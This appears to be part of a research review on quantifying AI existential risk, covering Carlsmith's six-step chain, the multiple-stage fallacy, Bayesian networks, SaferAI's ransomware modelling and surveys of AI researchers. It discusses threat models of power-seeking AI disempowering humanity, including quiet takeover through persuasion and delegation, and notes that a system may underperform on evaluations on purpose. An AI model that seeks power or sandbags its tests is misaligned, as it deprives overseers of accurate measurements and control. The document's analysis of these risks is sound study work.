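The disagreement about the catastrophe step differs in kind from the other two. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe if almost all humans permanently lost power. Carlsmith regards this as mostly a question of ethics, and he saw little reason to defer on it to people chosen for their skill at forecasting. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their answers from 0.2% to 0.5%.

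Carlsmith had moved only slightly towards the forecasters' numbers, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far a good record on short-range questions carries over to 2070. Some of their other answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but gave artificial general intelligence, or AGI, only 40%. These answers do not contradict each other, because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith questioned whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

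The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their answers. Part of the gap may arise because the answers are medians, and multiplying medians does not usually give the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% and 50%. The medians multiply to 25%, but the median of the three people's products is 9%. This cannot explain the gap in Kokotajlo's figures, because they come from one person. His steps multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%.

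### The case against long chains

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the method biases the answer downward. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near one half. The product of n such probabilities is near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Six probabilities drawn independently at random between 10% and 90% would also have a product of about 1.6% on average.

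Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the same institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, described in the reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2% at most. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

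Yudkowsky thinks forecasters who split an event into stages like this go wrong in three ways. They fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. If Trump has won four stages, he is a much stronger candidate than Silver believed. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump gathered enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, which was Silver's last stage. Finally, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

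Carlsmith had listed mostly the same dangers in his report, and he tried to guard against them by restating the argument in three steps. He assigned 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty, and 20% to a catastrophe following from both, which again multiply to about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence, since he chose the numbers to be consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. Soares tried the same exercise with less concern for consistency. His quick answers for three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For six steps, they were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the eight-point drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy himself.

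But the drop is small compared with the gap between 69% and Carlsmith's 5%. Soares recognised that most of that gap comes from beliefs about AI. He thought it very hard for an AI system to cause a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so he expected few warnings of that size. He also expected people to waste any warnings they got. He cited the response to COVID-19, a far more expensive disaster that he predicted would not even end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but answered that much smaller nuclear accidents had changed policy, and that an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war. He was still considering a higher probability of disempowerment, because trillion-dollar failures and full disempowerment may occur together more often than he had assumed.

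Carlsmith defended the method by replying that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. Squeezing an argument into one or two steps can hide how much it assumes. Jeff Kaufman had multiplied probabilities to estimate the odds that cryonics works, meaning that doctors can one day revive people who were frozen after death. In a reply added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he said that all his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. So a careful estimator can avoid at least two of Yudkowsky's three errors, and a long chain of steps does not prove that the resulting estimate is too low.

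Soares also objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that requires every step, because humanity then survives if any one step fails. He suggested writing survival as a chain instead, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for the three conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He would rather ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it avoids one particular catastrophe.

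Carlsmith found the survival chain helpful but doubted that all three conditions are necessary, since people might survive a short timeline or solve an easy problem with mediocre research. Someone who is 50% sure that all three are necessary, and who gives survival a 95% chance if they are not, would put the overall chance of survival at 0.5 × 22.5% + 0.5 × 95%, or about 59%, instead of 22.5%. Readers should not assume that the steps in either chain are necessary.

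### Adding another route

Carlsmith's own candidates for missing routes include a world in which alignment turns out not to be especially hard but people get it wrong anyway. His chain gives that world no risk. It has a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 31%, which is larger than the 21% for the world where alignment is hard. Let q be the chance that misaligned systems still cause a trillion-dollar failure there, and keep his 40% and 95% for what follows. The two worlds cannot both occur, so their risks add:

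P = 5.1% + 0.312 × q × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1% + 11.9% × q

| Chance of a high-impact failure when alignment is not especially hard (q) | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 0% (Carlsmith's chain) | 5.1% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 8.7% |
| 65% (same as when alignment is hard) | 12.8% |

At 10%, the extra route adds about as much as the percentage point or two that Carlsmith allowed for. To double his total, the route would have to reach 43%, or disempowerment in the original chain would have to rise from 40% to 80%. In this model, one overlooked route matters less than a serious mistake about a late step, unless the route is almost as dangerous as the main one. Lifland's answers suggest that routes outside power-seeking have a similar effect. He gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% to any kind of existential catastrophe from AI.

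*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a modeller who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many separate routes to catastrophe could end up with too high a total. The post's author rarely sees anyone add up the probabilities, and suspects that people more often just call the case for a risk "disjunctive", meaning that any one of the listed conditions is enough, and let the listener imagine a high total.

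However, errors build up differently in the two kinds of model. If an estimator understates each of ten steps by a tenth, the product is 65% too low, because the errors multiply. If the estimator overstates each of ten small, separate routes by a tenth, the total is only about a tenth too high. Lists of routes give totals that are far too high when people refuse to give very small numbers. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 0.1%, the total risk is 1%, but an estimator who never goes below 2% for any route will get 18%. That estimator can keep raising the total by splitting one route into several, just as a sceptic can lower the total in a model built from steps by splitting a step.

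*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* files Carlsmith's model under "all conditions needed" and Soares's under "any condition is enough", and calls both simplifications. A real disaster might need A and B together, or else C alone. If the three are independent, the probability is

P = 1 − (1 − P(A) × P(B)) × (1 − P(C)).

This is a small fault tree, like the one for inadvertent nuclear war. A and B meet at an AND junction, and C joins at an OR junction. Barrett and Baum have also drawn a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To draw a tree, the modeller has to specify which conditions each route requires, which a single chain can't show.

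### Networks of causes

A fault tree with independent inputs still cannot capture the main point about Trump, which is that one hidden fact can make every step more likely at once. A Bayesian network can. It is a diagram of linked variables in which each has a table of probabilities given the variables that influence it, called its parents. The probability of any full set of outcomes is the product of the entries that apply:

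P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and all of them depend on whether the world handles AI carelessly or carefully, each of which has a 50% chance. In a careless world, every step has a 90% probability, and in a careful one, 10%. Someone who considers any step by itself will correctly say 50%. But multiplying the three gives 12.5%, and the true probability is

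0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

A chain gives the same answer if the estimator conditions each step on the earlier ones. The right inputs are 50%, 82% and 89%, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless. After one step, the probability of a careless world has risen to 90%. Few people would arrive at 82% and 89% unaided. With six steps of this kind, multiplying the unconditional 50% probabilities gives 1.6%, but the true answer is 27%.

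This strongly supports Soares only if the steps share a cause. Carlsmith agreed that a good formulation should state such causes as separate premises, and he suggested a fast rise in AI capabilities and general incompetence as candidates. But he saw no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should be connected to when APS systems arrive or how well governments respond. A modeller would leave those links out of a network.

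The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project has built an expanded version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing models as diagrams of linked boxes. A user can open any box, replace the assumption inside and see how the result changes. The model keeps Carlsmith's six propositions and adds a way to represent how widely experts disagree about each one and to carry that uncertainty through the model.

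MTAIR also gives weight to outside evidence, meaning reasons to distrust the whole argument rather than any particular step. One such reason is that long, abstract arguments about the future often prove wrong in ways nobody foresaw. The model treats outside evidence like a second expert's estimate, which the user combines with the estimate from the steps. Participants in a workshop on the model pointed out that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI were near, and wanted outside evidence to count as much as the steps. If the steps give 5% and the outside evidence gives 1%, the average with equal weights is 3%.

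Participants in the same workshop found problems with Carlsmith's steps that more accurate probabilities would not fix. The high-impact failure step, with its trillion-dollar threshold, fits poorly with a quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain power legally, through delegation, persuasion and economic pressure, without causing visible damage on the way. The alignment difficulty step covers too many situations. It can be true when every advanced system is misaligned, and also when careful developers have aligned systems that could help defend against those of reckless developers. Anyone estimating the probability of high-impact failure has to average over both situations. Several participants wanted to split the alignment step into how likely people are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

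They also wanted to break "advanced capability" into measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and propaganda. The order in which systems gain abilities could matter too. A system that understands its strategic position before it can plan well might attempt clumsy manipulation that people notice in time. One that gains dangerous technical skills first might carry out a single disastrous act, such as designing a bioweapon, without understanding its position.

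The economist Tyler Cowen complained that, after about 20 years of serious discussion, nobody had a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. MTAIR answers that only the early steps can draw on technical models of AI progress. Similarly, COVID-19 models had equations for how infection spreads, but modellers had to use their judgement about how the public would respond. A modeller still needs wargames, experts or forecasters to put a number on disempowerment, the step on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most.

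Researchers have also started using language models to extract Bayesian networks from written arguments, which saves much of the labour of drawing them. But a faithful extraction includes a shared cause only if the writer mentioned it, so the network can repeat the omission it was supposed to correct.

### Mapping the routes before giving numbers

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki trace failures from their start to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, without assigning probabilities. The starting points include misaligned systems, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that rushes deployment. They reject a single formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because a factor that is essential on one route may not matter on another. For example, people could do severe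 harm with a system that has little autonomy.

A route to existential catastrophe that runs through a disaster can be broken into a typical sequence: a hazard has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and attempts to preserve or restore what is left also fail. Each transition needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI system can cause severe disruption does little to establish whether anyone would survive it. A claim of extinction needs a further argument, because people live in many places and very different conditions, and some may adapt.

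Permanent disempowerment can also happen as people hand over important decisions, become less able to act on their own, and eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back. This need not involve anything that looks like a trillion-dollar accident, which supports the workshop's complaint about Carlsmith's fourth step. Carlsmith thinks that nearly any story of existential catastrophe includes that much damage. That is plausible if losing control of the economy counts as damage, but then the step no longer describes a warning that people might notice and act on.

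A map of this kind helps modellers structure a model before they put numbers in it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking a transition lowers the risk from that route only, and that routes can share weaknesses. A modeller needs to know both before deciding where to put the AND and OR junctions. However, policymakers cannot use the map to determine how large the risk is or which of two policies reduces it more.

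### Choosing the number of steps

Adding steps to a model makes it easier to challenge but also compounds its errors. If an estimator understates the probability of every step by 10%, the overall probability is 27% too low with three steps and 47% too low with six. A step is therefore worth adding only if people disagree about it for reasons specific to that step or if separate evidence bears on it.

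By this test, Carlsmith was right to use more than three steps. He considers three about the minimum, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. His shorter version, though, combines high-impact failure, disempowerment and catastrophe into a single estimate of 20%. If Good Judgment had used that version, it would have found that the superforecasters were far more optimistic about the outcome, but it would have missed that their optimism was mostly about disempowerment and that a factor of 2.4 in the difference came from the meaning of "catastrophe". For the same reason, the modeller might drop the catastrophe step and estimate permanent disempowerment directly, leaving readers to judge how bad it would be.

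It is better to merge correlated steps, or to place them under a common cause in a network. For example, a modeller who suspects that trillion-dollar failures usually lead to disempowerment could ask for the probability that both happen. People then don't have to imagine a world they find very unlikely and reason carefully about what would happen in it. Every step should also be necessary on every route to catastrophe that the model claims to cover. If a step isn't, the modeller can add a branch or, as Carlsmith did, say that the result is a lower bound.

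The easiest check is to estimate the same event in several ways. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Kokotajlo's two estimates, 44% and 65%, differ so much that at least one must be wrong. He could look for the cause by rechecking his conditional probabilities or by listing the routes to catastrophe that his six steps leave out. A modeller can also compare estimates from a shorter chain of steps and from a chain that leads to survival. Averaging the estimates would hide the differences between them.

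## Modelling particular AI harms with measurable inputs

Nobody can measure the chance that AI systems will disempower almost everyone, so some researchers model a single, smaller harm, such as ransomware attacks on small companies. They map the steps from a dangerous AI ability to the damage, and base some of the model's inputs on tests of real AI systems.

This approach derives from probabilistic risk assessment, the method Hellman wanted to apply to nuclear deterrence. The method gained prominence in the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues recount in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Engineers at nuclear plants use it to find where an extra safeguard would help most.

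An engineer can work out how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators and transformers. This part of the method does not carry over to AI, so the numbers for an AI model have to come from other sources. A neural network has no such parts with known failure rates, its developers keep changing it, and a capable system might fail in ways that nobody put on the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

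### SaferAI's method

The research organisation SaferAI takes them from crime statistics, experts and test scores. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. They start from four quantities:

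expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The table shows the arithmetic with invented numbers.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $31.5 million |

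No single quantity rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples. The increase of $21.5 million is the risk that AI adds.

The modeller begins by choosing a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the method of attack. Murray and colleagues' lists of each allow 560 combinations. They picked nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and favoured common, realistic attacks that they expected AI to help with.

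The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. The inputs come from police and security-company data and from case studies, mostly from two or three years earlier. An expert then reviews them. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch large errors, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data.

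The chance of success needs the most detail. Murray and colleagues split it into steps the attacker must complete, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiply the conditional probabilities as Carlsmith did. In the invented example, three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25% give the 5%. If AI helps only with the last step and raises it to 35%, the overall chance rises to 7%, and defenders know which step to work on. If an attacker can try two methods for a step, each with a 30% chance, the chance of completing it is 51% if the methods are independent. If trying one rules out the other, the chance stays at 30%.

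To estimate how much AI changes each quantity, the modeller links the quantity to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts what the quantity would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve and attackers had full use of the system.

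The five answers form a curve. In the invented example, an expert might put the chance of success at 5.5% for the easiest task, 7% for the third and 12% for the hardest. When a new AI system comes out, the modeller finds the hardest task the system can solve and reads the chance off the curve, without asking the experts again.

The benchmark scores then go at the top of a Bayesian network, so a more capable system can raise several inputs at once. This accounts for one of the shared causes that a simple chain misses, but not all. Easier attacks would probably attract more attackers, and the network doesn't link the two. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI doubles both the number of attackers and their chance of success, and a 50% chance that it changes neither. Multiplying the separate averages gives 2.25 times the baseline damage, but the correct average is 2.5 times.

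The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Using one expert per run avoids mixing a pessimist's high estimates with other experts' lower ones.

The resulting spread is easy to misread because it shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. An attack that happens once a century and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Someone could be 90% sure of that average and still expect no damage in 99 years out of 100. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with fat tails and recommend modelling those separately.

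### Results for ransomware

Murray and colleagues asked a panel of human experts about one scenario, ransomware attacks by criminal groups on small companies. They approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. The model had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made about 50 estimates twice, before and after a group discussion.

That took too much expert time to repeat for all nine scenarios, so for the rest the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts. They compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%.

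Because the model multiplies its inputs, these gaps grew in the results. Both groups expected AI to increase the total damage, but in some cases the humans expected an increase more than ten times as large. The humans' results were also so skewed that at least three quarters of the simulated values fell below the average. A reader who sees only the average would not know this.

The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower figure for a harder task. This should not happen, because a system that can do the harder task can also do all the easier ones. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

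The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A system able to do every benchmark task increased it much further. AI affected all four quantities, and neither amateur nor expert attackers gained consistently more. Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios where they expected AI to help, so the seven-out-of-nine result is weak evidence about cybercrime in general. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

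### More harms, coarser numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover far more of the ways AI could harm society. Assessors examine a system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, look for harms that each could lead to, and trace how those harms could spread. They assign each harm a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the answers into a report card.

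The bands span orders of magnitude because, for events without precedent, they think a precise probability would claim too much. Murray and colleagues quote the formula they suggest for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

If an assessor puts the first factor between 10% and 100%, the second between 1% and 10%, and the third between 0.1% and 1%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. This range may reflect all that anyone knows, but it is too wide for the assessor to tell whether a safeguard that halves the risk is working. The formula also assumes that a person misuses the system, so it would need a different middle factor for a system that acts against everyone's wishes.

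Murray and colleagues think this approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They wanted a single figure for total risk, but their own method couldn't cover every scenario because they found that experts could only estimate those described in great detail.

### AI and human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked directly about the final harm. For its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

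*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median expert baseline of 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming language models had reached several levels of ability, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Participants also forecast the risk under various safeguards, which makes the study more useful for policy than a single probability would be.

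The 1.5% is a conditional probability, so the fivefold increase is not necessarily all an effect of AI. If language models match top virologists by 2028, other technology has probably moved quickly too, and some of the extra risk may come from that. The experts also had to judge the whole path from test score to epidemic in one step, so a reader who disagrees with the 1.5% cannot tell which part of the path to dispute.

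The company Active Site later tested one part of this in a 2025 randomised trial, which measured whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute had people forecast the result. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered the probability they gave to a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their forecasts moved closer together.

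They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. So in their view, laboratory skill is one obstacle among several. A modeller who assumed that risk rises in proportion to skill would estimate a likelihood two and a half times as high as theirs.

### Harms nobody has listed

Each of these methods requires somebody to think of the harm first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. It proposes a routine for imagining catastrophes in the last group.

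Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, down to the street corner and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent body to write AI catastrophes in similar detail. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate for each story the number of such events per year, λ, and the average loss, ξ. The body would add up the results, publish them and write the next story:

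expected yearly loss = sum of λ × ξ over all observed and imagined events

If underwriters expect an event once in 200 years with a loss of $40 billion, it adds $200 million to the expected annual loss. If an analyst who works only from history has a 25% chance of thinking of the event anyway, the analyst's estimate is on average $150 million a year too low.

Carpenter and colleagues insist that the writers should not set the probabilities. Writers need to be imaginative, and underwriters can then sceptically give a frightening story a frequency close to zero. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of this arrangement, because its questions were mainly about losses. Insurers have less practice at estimating the frequency of something that has never happened.

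Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased storytelling improves the estimate if it produces new scenarios, but this is true only if the underwriters are roughly right. By their own analysis, anxious underwriters could push the total so high that a regulator bans a technology, in which case an analyst who ignored the story would have come closer to the truth. No one can check the underwriters' estimates against an outcome until the event happens.

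The total across the stories leaves out any story that nobody has imagined. Each new story makes that remainder smaller, but nobody knows how large it was to begin with, and people who have worked through many stories may become too confident that little is left. A misaligned AI system might be more likely to take actions that people have not thought of, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

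### How far the measurements reach

SaferAI's method is the most closely tied to measurements, but a benchmark is useful only while AI systems still fail some of its tasks. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. The experts' curve ends at the hardest task, so the model's result is the same for any system that can do that task, however capable the system is. A harder benchmark would extend the curve, but the experts would have to redo their estimates. This limitation matters most for existential risk, because any system able to cause an existential catastrophe would almost certainly be past the end of the curve.

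A score can also understate what a system can do, because testers may fail to bring out all its abilities or the system may underperform on purpose. Every model that uses the score would then produce estimates that are too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all their others if they included it.

Estimating harm from a benchmark score requires judgement. Cybench and BountyBench, for example, don't test the ability to deceive people, although some of the modelled attacks depend on it, so the experts had to guess at that ability from technical tasks. Both groups saw the same scores when they disagreed tenfold over ransomware, so measuring the scores more precisely would not have brought their estimates closer.

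The judgements can at least be tested. One of the models predicts that once AI systems can do all the BountyBench tasks, criminal groups will each make many more ransomware attacks, enough for security companies to notice. The model needs revising if no such increase occurs, but the cause of any increase may be unclear because attackers, defences and AI systems all change together. Murray and colleagues also want to predict the results of controlled trials in advance, which would be a cleaner test.

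The choice of scenarios has started to look dated. Murray and colleagues favoured familiar attacks and left out novel ones, such as those in which an AI agent is itself the attacker, because they thought these would probably be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Within that time, a swarm of agents inside OpenAI hacked another company, a real case of a kind of attack they had treated as imaginary. One incident does not prove them wrong about the share of the damage.

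### From one harm to existential risk

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one in 80,000 people worldwide. To turn the experts' 1.5% into an existential risk, a modeller needs the probability that such an epidemic goes on to destroy humanity or its future. As a very rough estimate, under the power law that Corral fitted to past epidemics, about 2% of those that kill more than 100,000 would reach a death toll equal to the present world population. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.03% a year, or about 3% if that continued for a century, which is close to Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

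The match is very weak evidence. Corral's rival log-normal curve gives a result roughly 25 times lower. Neither curve includes any engineered diseases or accounts for survivors in remote places and whether they could rebuild. Almost all the uncertainty is in the factor that the biological study did not try to estimate.

The period has to change as well. SaferAI's models and the epidemic forecasts cover one year, and the risk will change as AI does. If the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic were 0.3% for three years and 1.5% for the next seven, the chance of at least one in the decade would be

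1 − 0.997³ × 0.985⁷ = 10.8%.

A modeller would then have to add the other harms. Treating them as independent would be wrong, because a system that is unexpectedly good at hacking may also be unexpectedly good at biology. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one harm, as it would for Ord's total, but raises the chance of several at once. Simultaneous harms matter most here, because a society dealing with failed power grids is less able to stop an epidemic.

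Some routes to existential catastrophe do not fit the method. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market, and the gradual loss of human control over important decisions looks much more like these harms than like a ransomware attack. They think the method could apply to sudden loss of control over an AI system. But that event cannot happen without AI, so the modeller would have no baseline to draw from crime statistics, and the "attacker" would be the system under test.

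The total would also need an allowance for harms that nobody has listed. Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks is such an allowance, and no benchmark or underwriter can supply that number.

A model of a single harm could most plausibly help with the fourth step of Carlsmith's chain, the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage. It would have to model an AI system pursuing its own ends instead of a criminal using one, and estimate the chance that damage exceeds a trillion dollars, since the average alone doesn't show it. The fifth step, from that damage to permanent disempowerment, would still rest on judgement.

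## Getting probabilities from experts, forecasters and the public

When modellers have nothing to measure, they have to rely on people's judgement. Researchers call a procedure for collecting these judgements an elicitation. They have surveyed thousands of AI scientists, run a forecasting tournament with prizes, and had small groups of people who disagree argue at length. The estimates depend heavily on whom they ask and how. In one experiment, one version of a question produced a median public estimate of extinction risk more than a million times lower than another version did.

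### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the best-known survey in October 2023 and described it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They found 18,459 working email addresses for people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that this reward brought in more replies. They described the subject only vaguely in the invitation, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to take part.

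Most questions went to a random subset of respondents. This kept the survey short and allowed tests of wording, because the groups that saw different versions were otherwise alike. Three groups each saw a different question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it, with no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
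| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, with no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the mean in the last row should be no higher than the mean in the first. It is 3.2 percentage points higher, and the standard error of the difference is only about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But a modeller who used the first row for the total risk from AI and the last for the part due to loss of control would be giving loss of control a higher probability than all AI causes combined.

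The mean estimate was less than two points lower with the 100-year limit, a difference that could be due to chance. Either researchers expect nearly all the risk to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

Almost all respondents also answered a question that asked them to assume somebody builds AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to extremely bad effects such as extinction. One would expect this figure to be higher than 16.2%, if anything, because the question takes very powerful AI for granted. People seem to give less to the worst outcome when they also have to leave room for good and middling ones.

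Answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 100%. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16%. A campaigner can quote the mean and a sceptic the median from the same data. The two figures come from different rules for pooling the answers, and neither describes a consensus.

Wording matters even more for timelines, the first input in Carlsmith's chain. Taken together, the respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The date for outperforming people at every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues also asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. On the question about tasks, the even chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.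 Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

They looked for signs that the people who replied differed from those who did not, and found nothing large. Still, 85% of the people they contacted are missing. If those people would have averaged 5% on the first question, the mean for everyone would be

0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 5% = 6.7%.

Researchers at AI Impacts have run this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*. The results of the latest, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. About a tenth of the people invited took part. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site Smartmania, gives a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. Hanania's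 *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes what appear to be the same results, with a quarter of researchers giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more.

The median for the undated question had been 5% in both 2022 and 2023, so it seems to have doubled, but the mean rose by less than two points. People often answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and when many answers are at those two values, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The comparison also assumes that the wording stayed the same, which matters because the 2023 question about losing control already had a median of 10%.

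Some surveys of researchers give modellers no probabilities to use. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that view whether they thought the probability of catastrophe was 2% or 60%.

### Volunteers and lower thresholds

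*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and the mean was 50.5%.

The people in the room had chosen to attend, and they picked a band instead of typing a number. The organisers had added the condition that AI develops "unimpeded", and more than two years of rapid AI progress separated the two surveys. It is unclear how much each of these contributed to the tenfold gap, so it would be a mistake to read the gap as a difference between the public and the experts.

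Interviews have the same problem in a stronger form. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to Smartmania, Palisade acknowledges that it recruited people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. A modeller can use the interviews to learn the reasons behind the numbers, but not to estimate what people at these companies typically believe.

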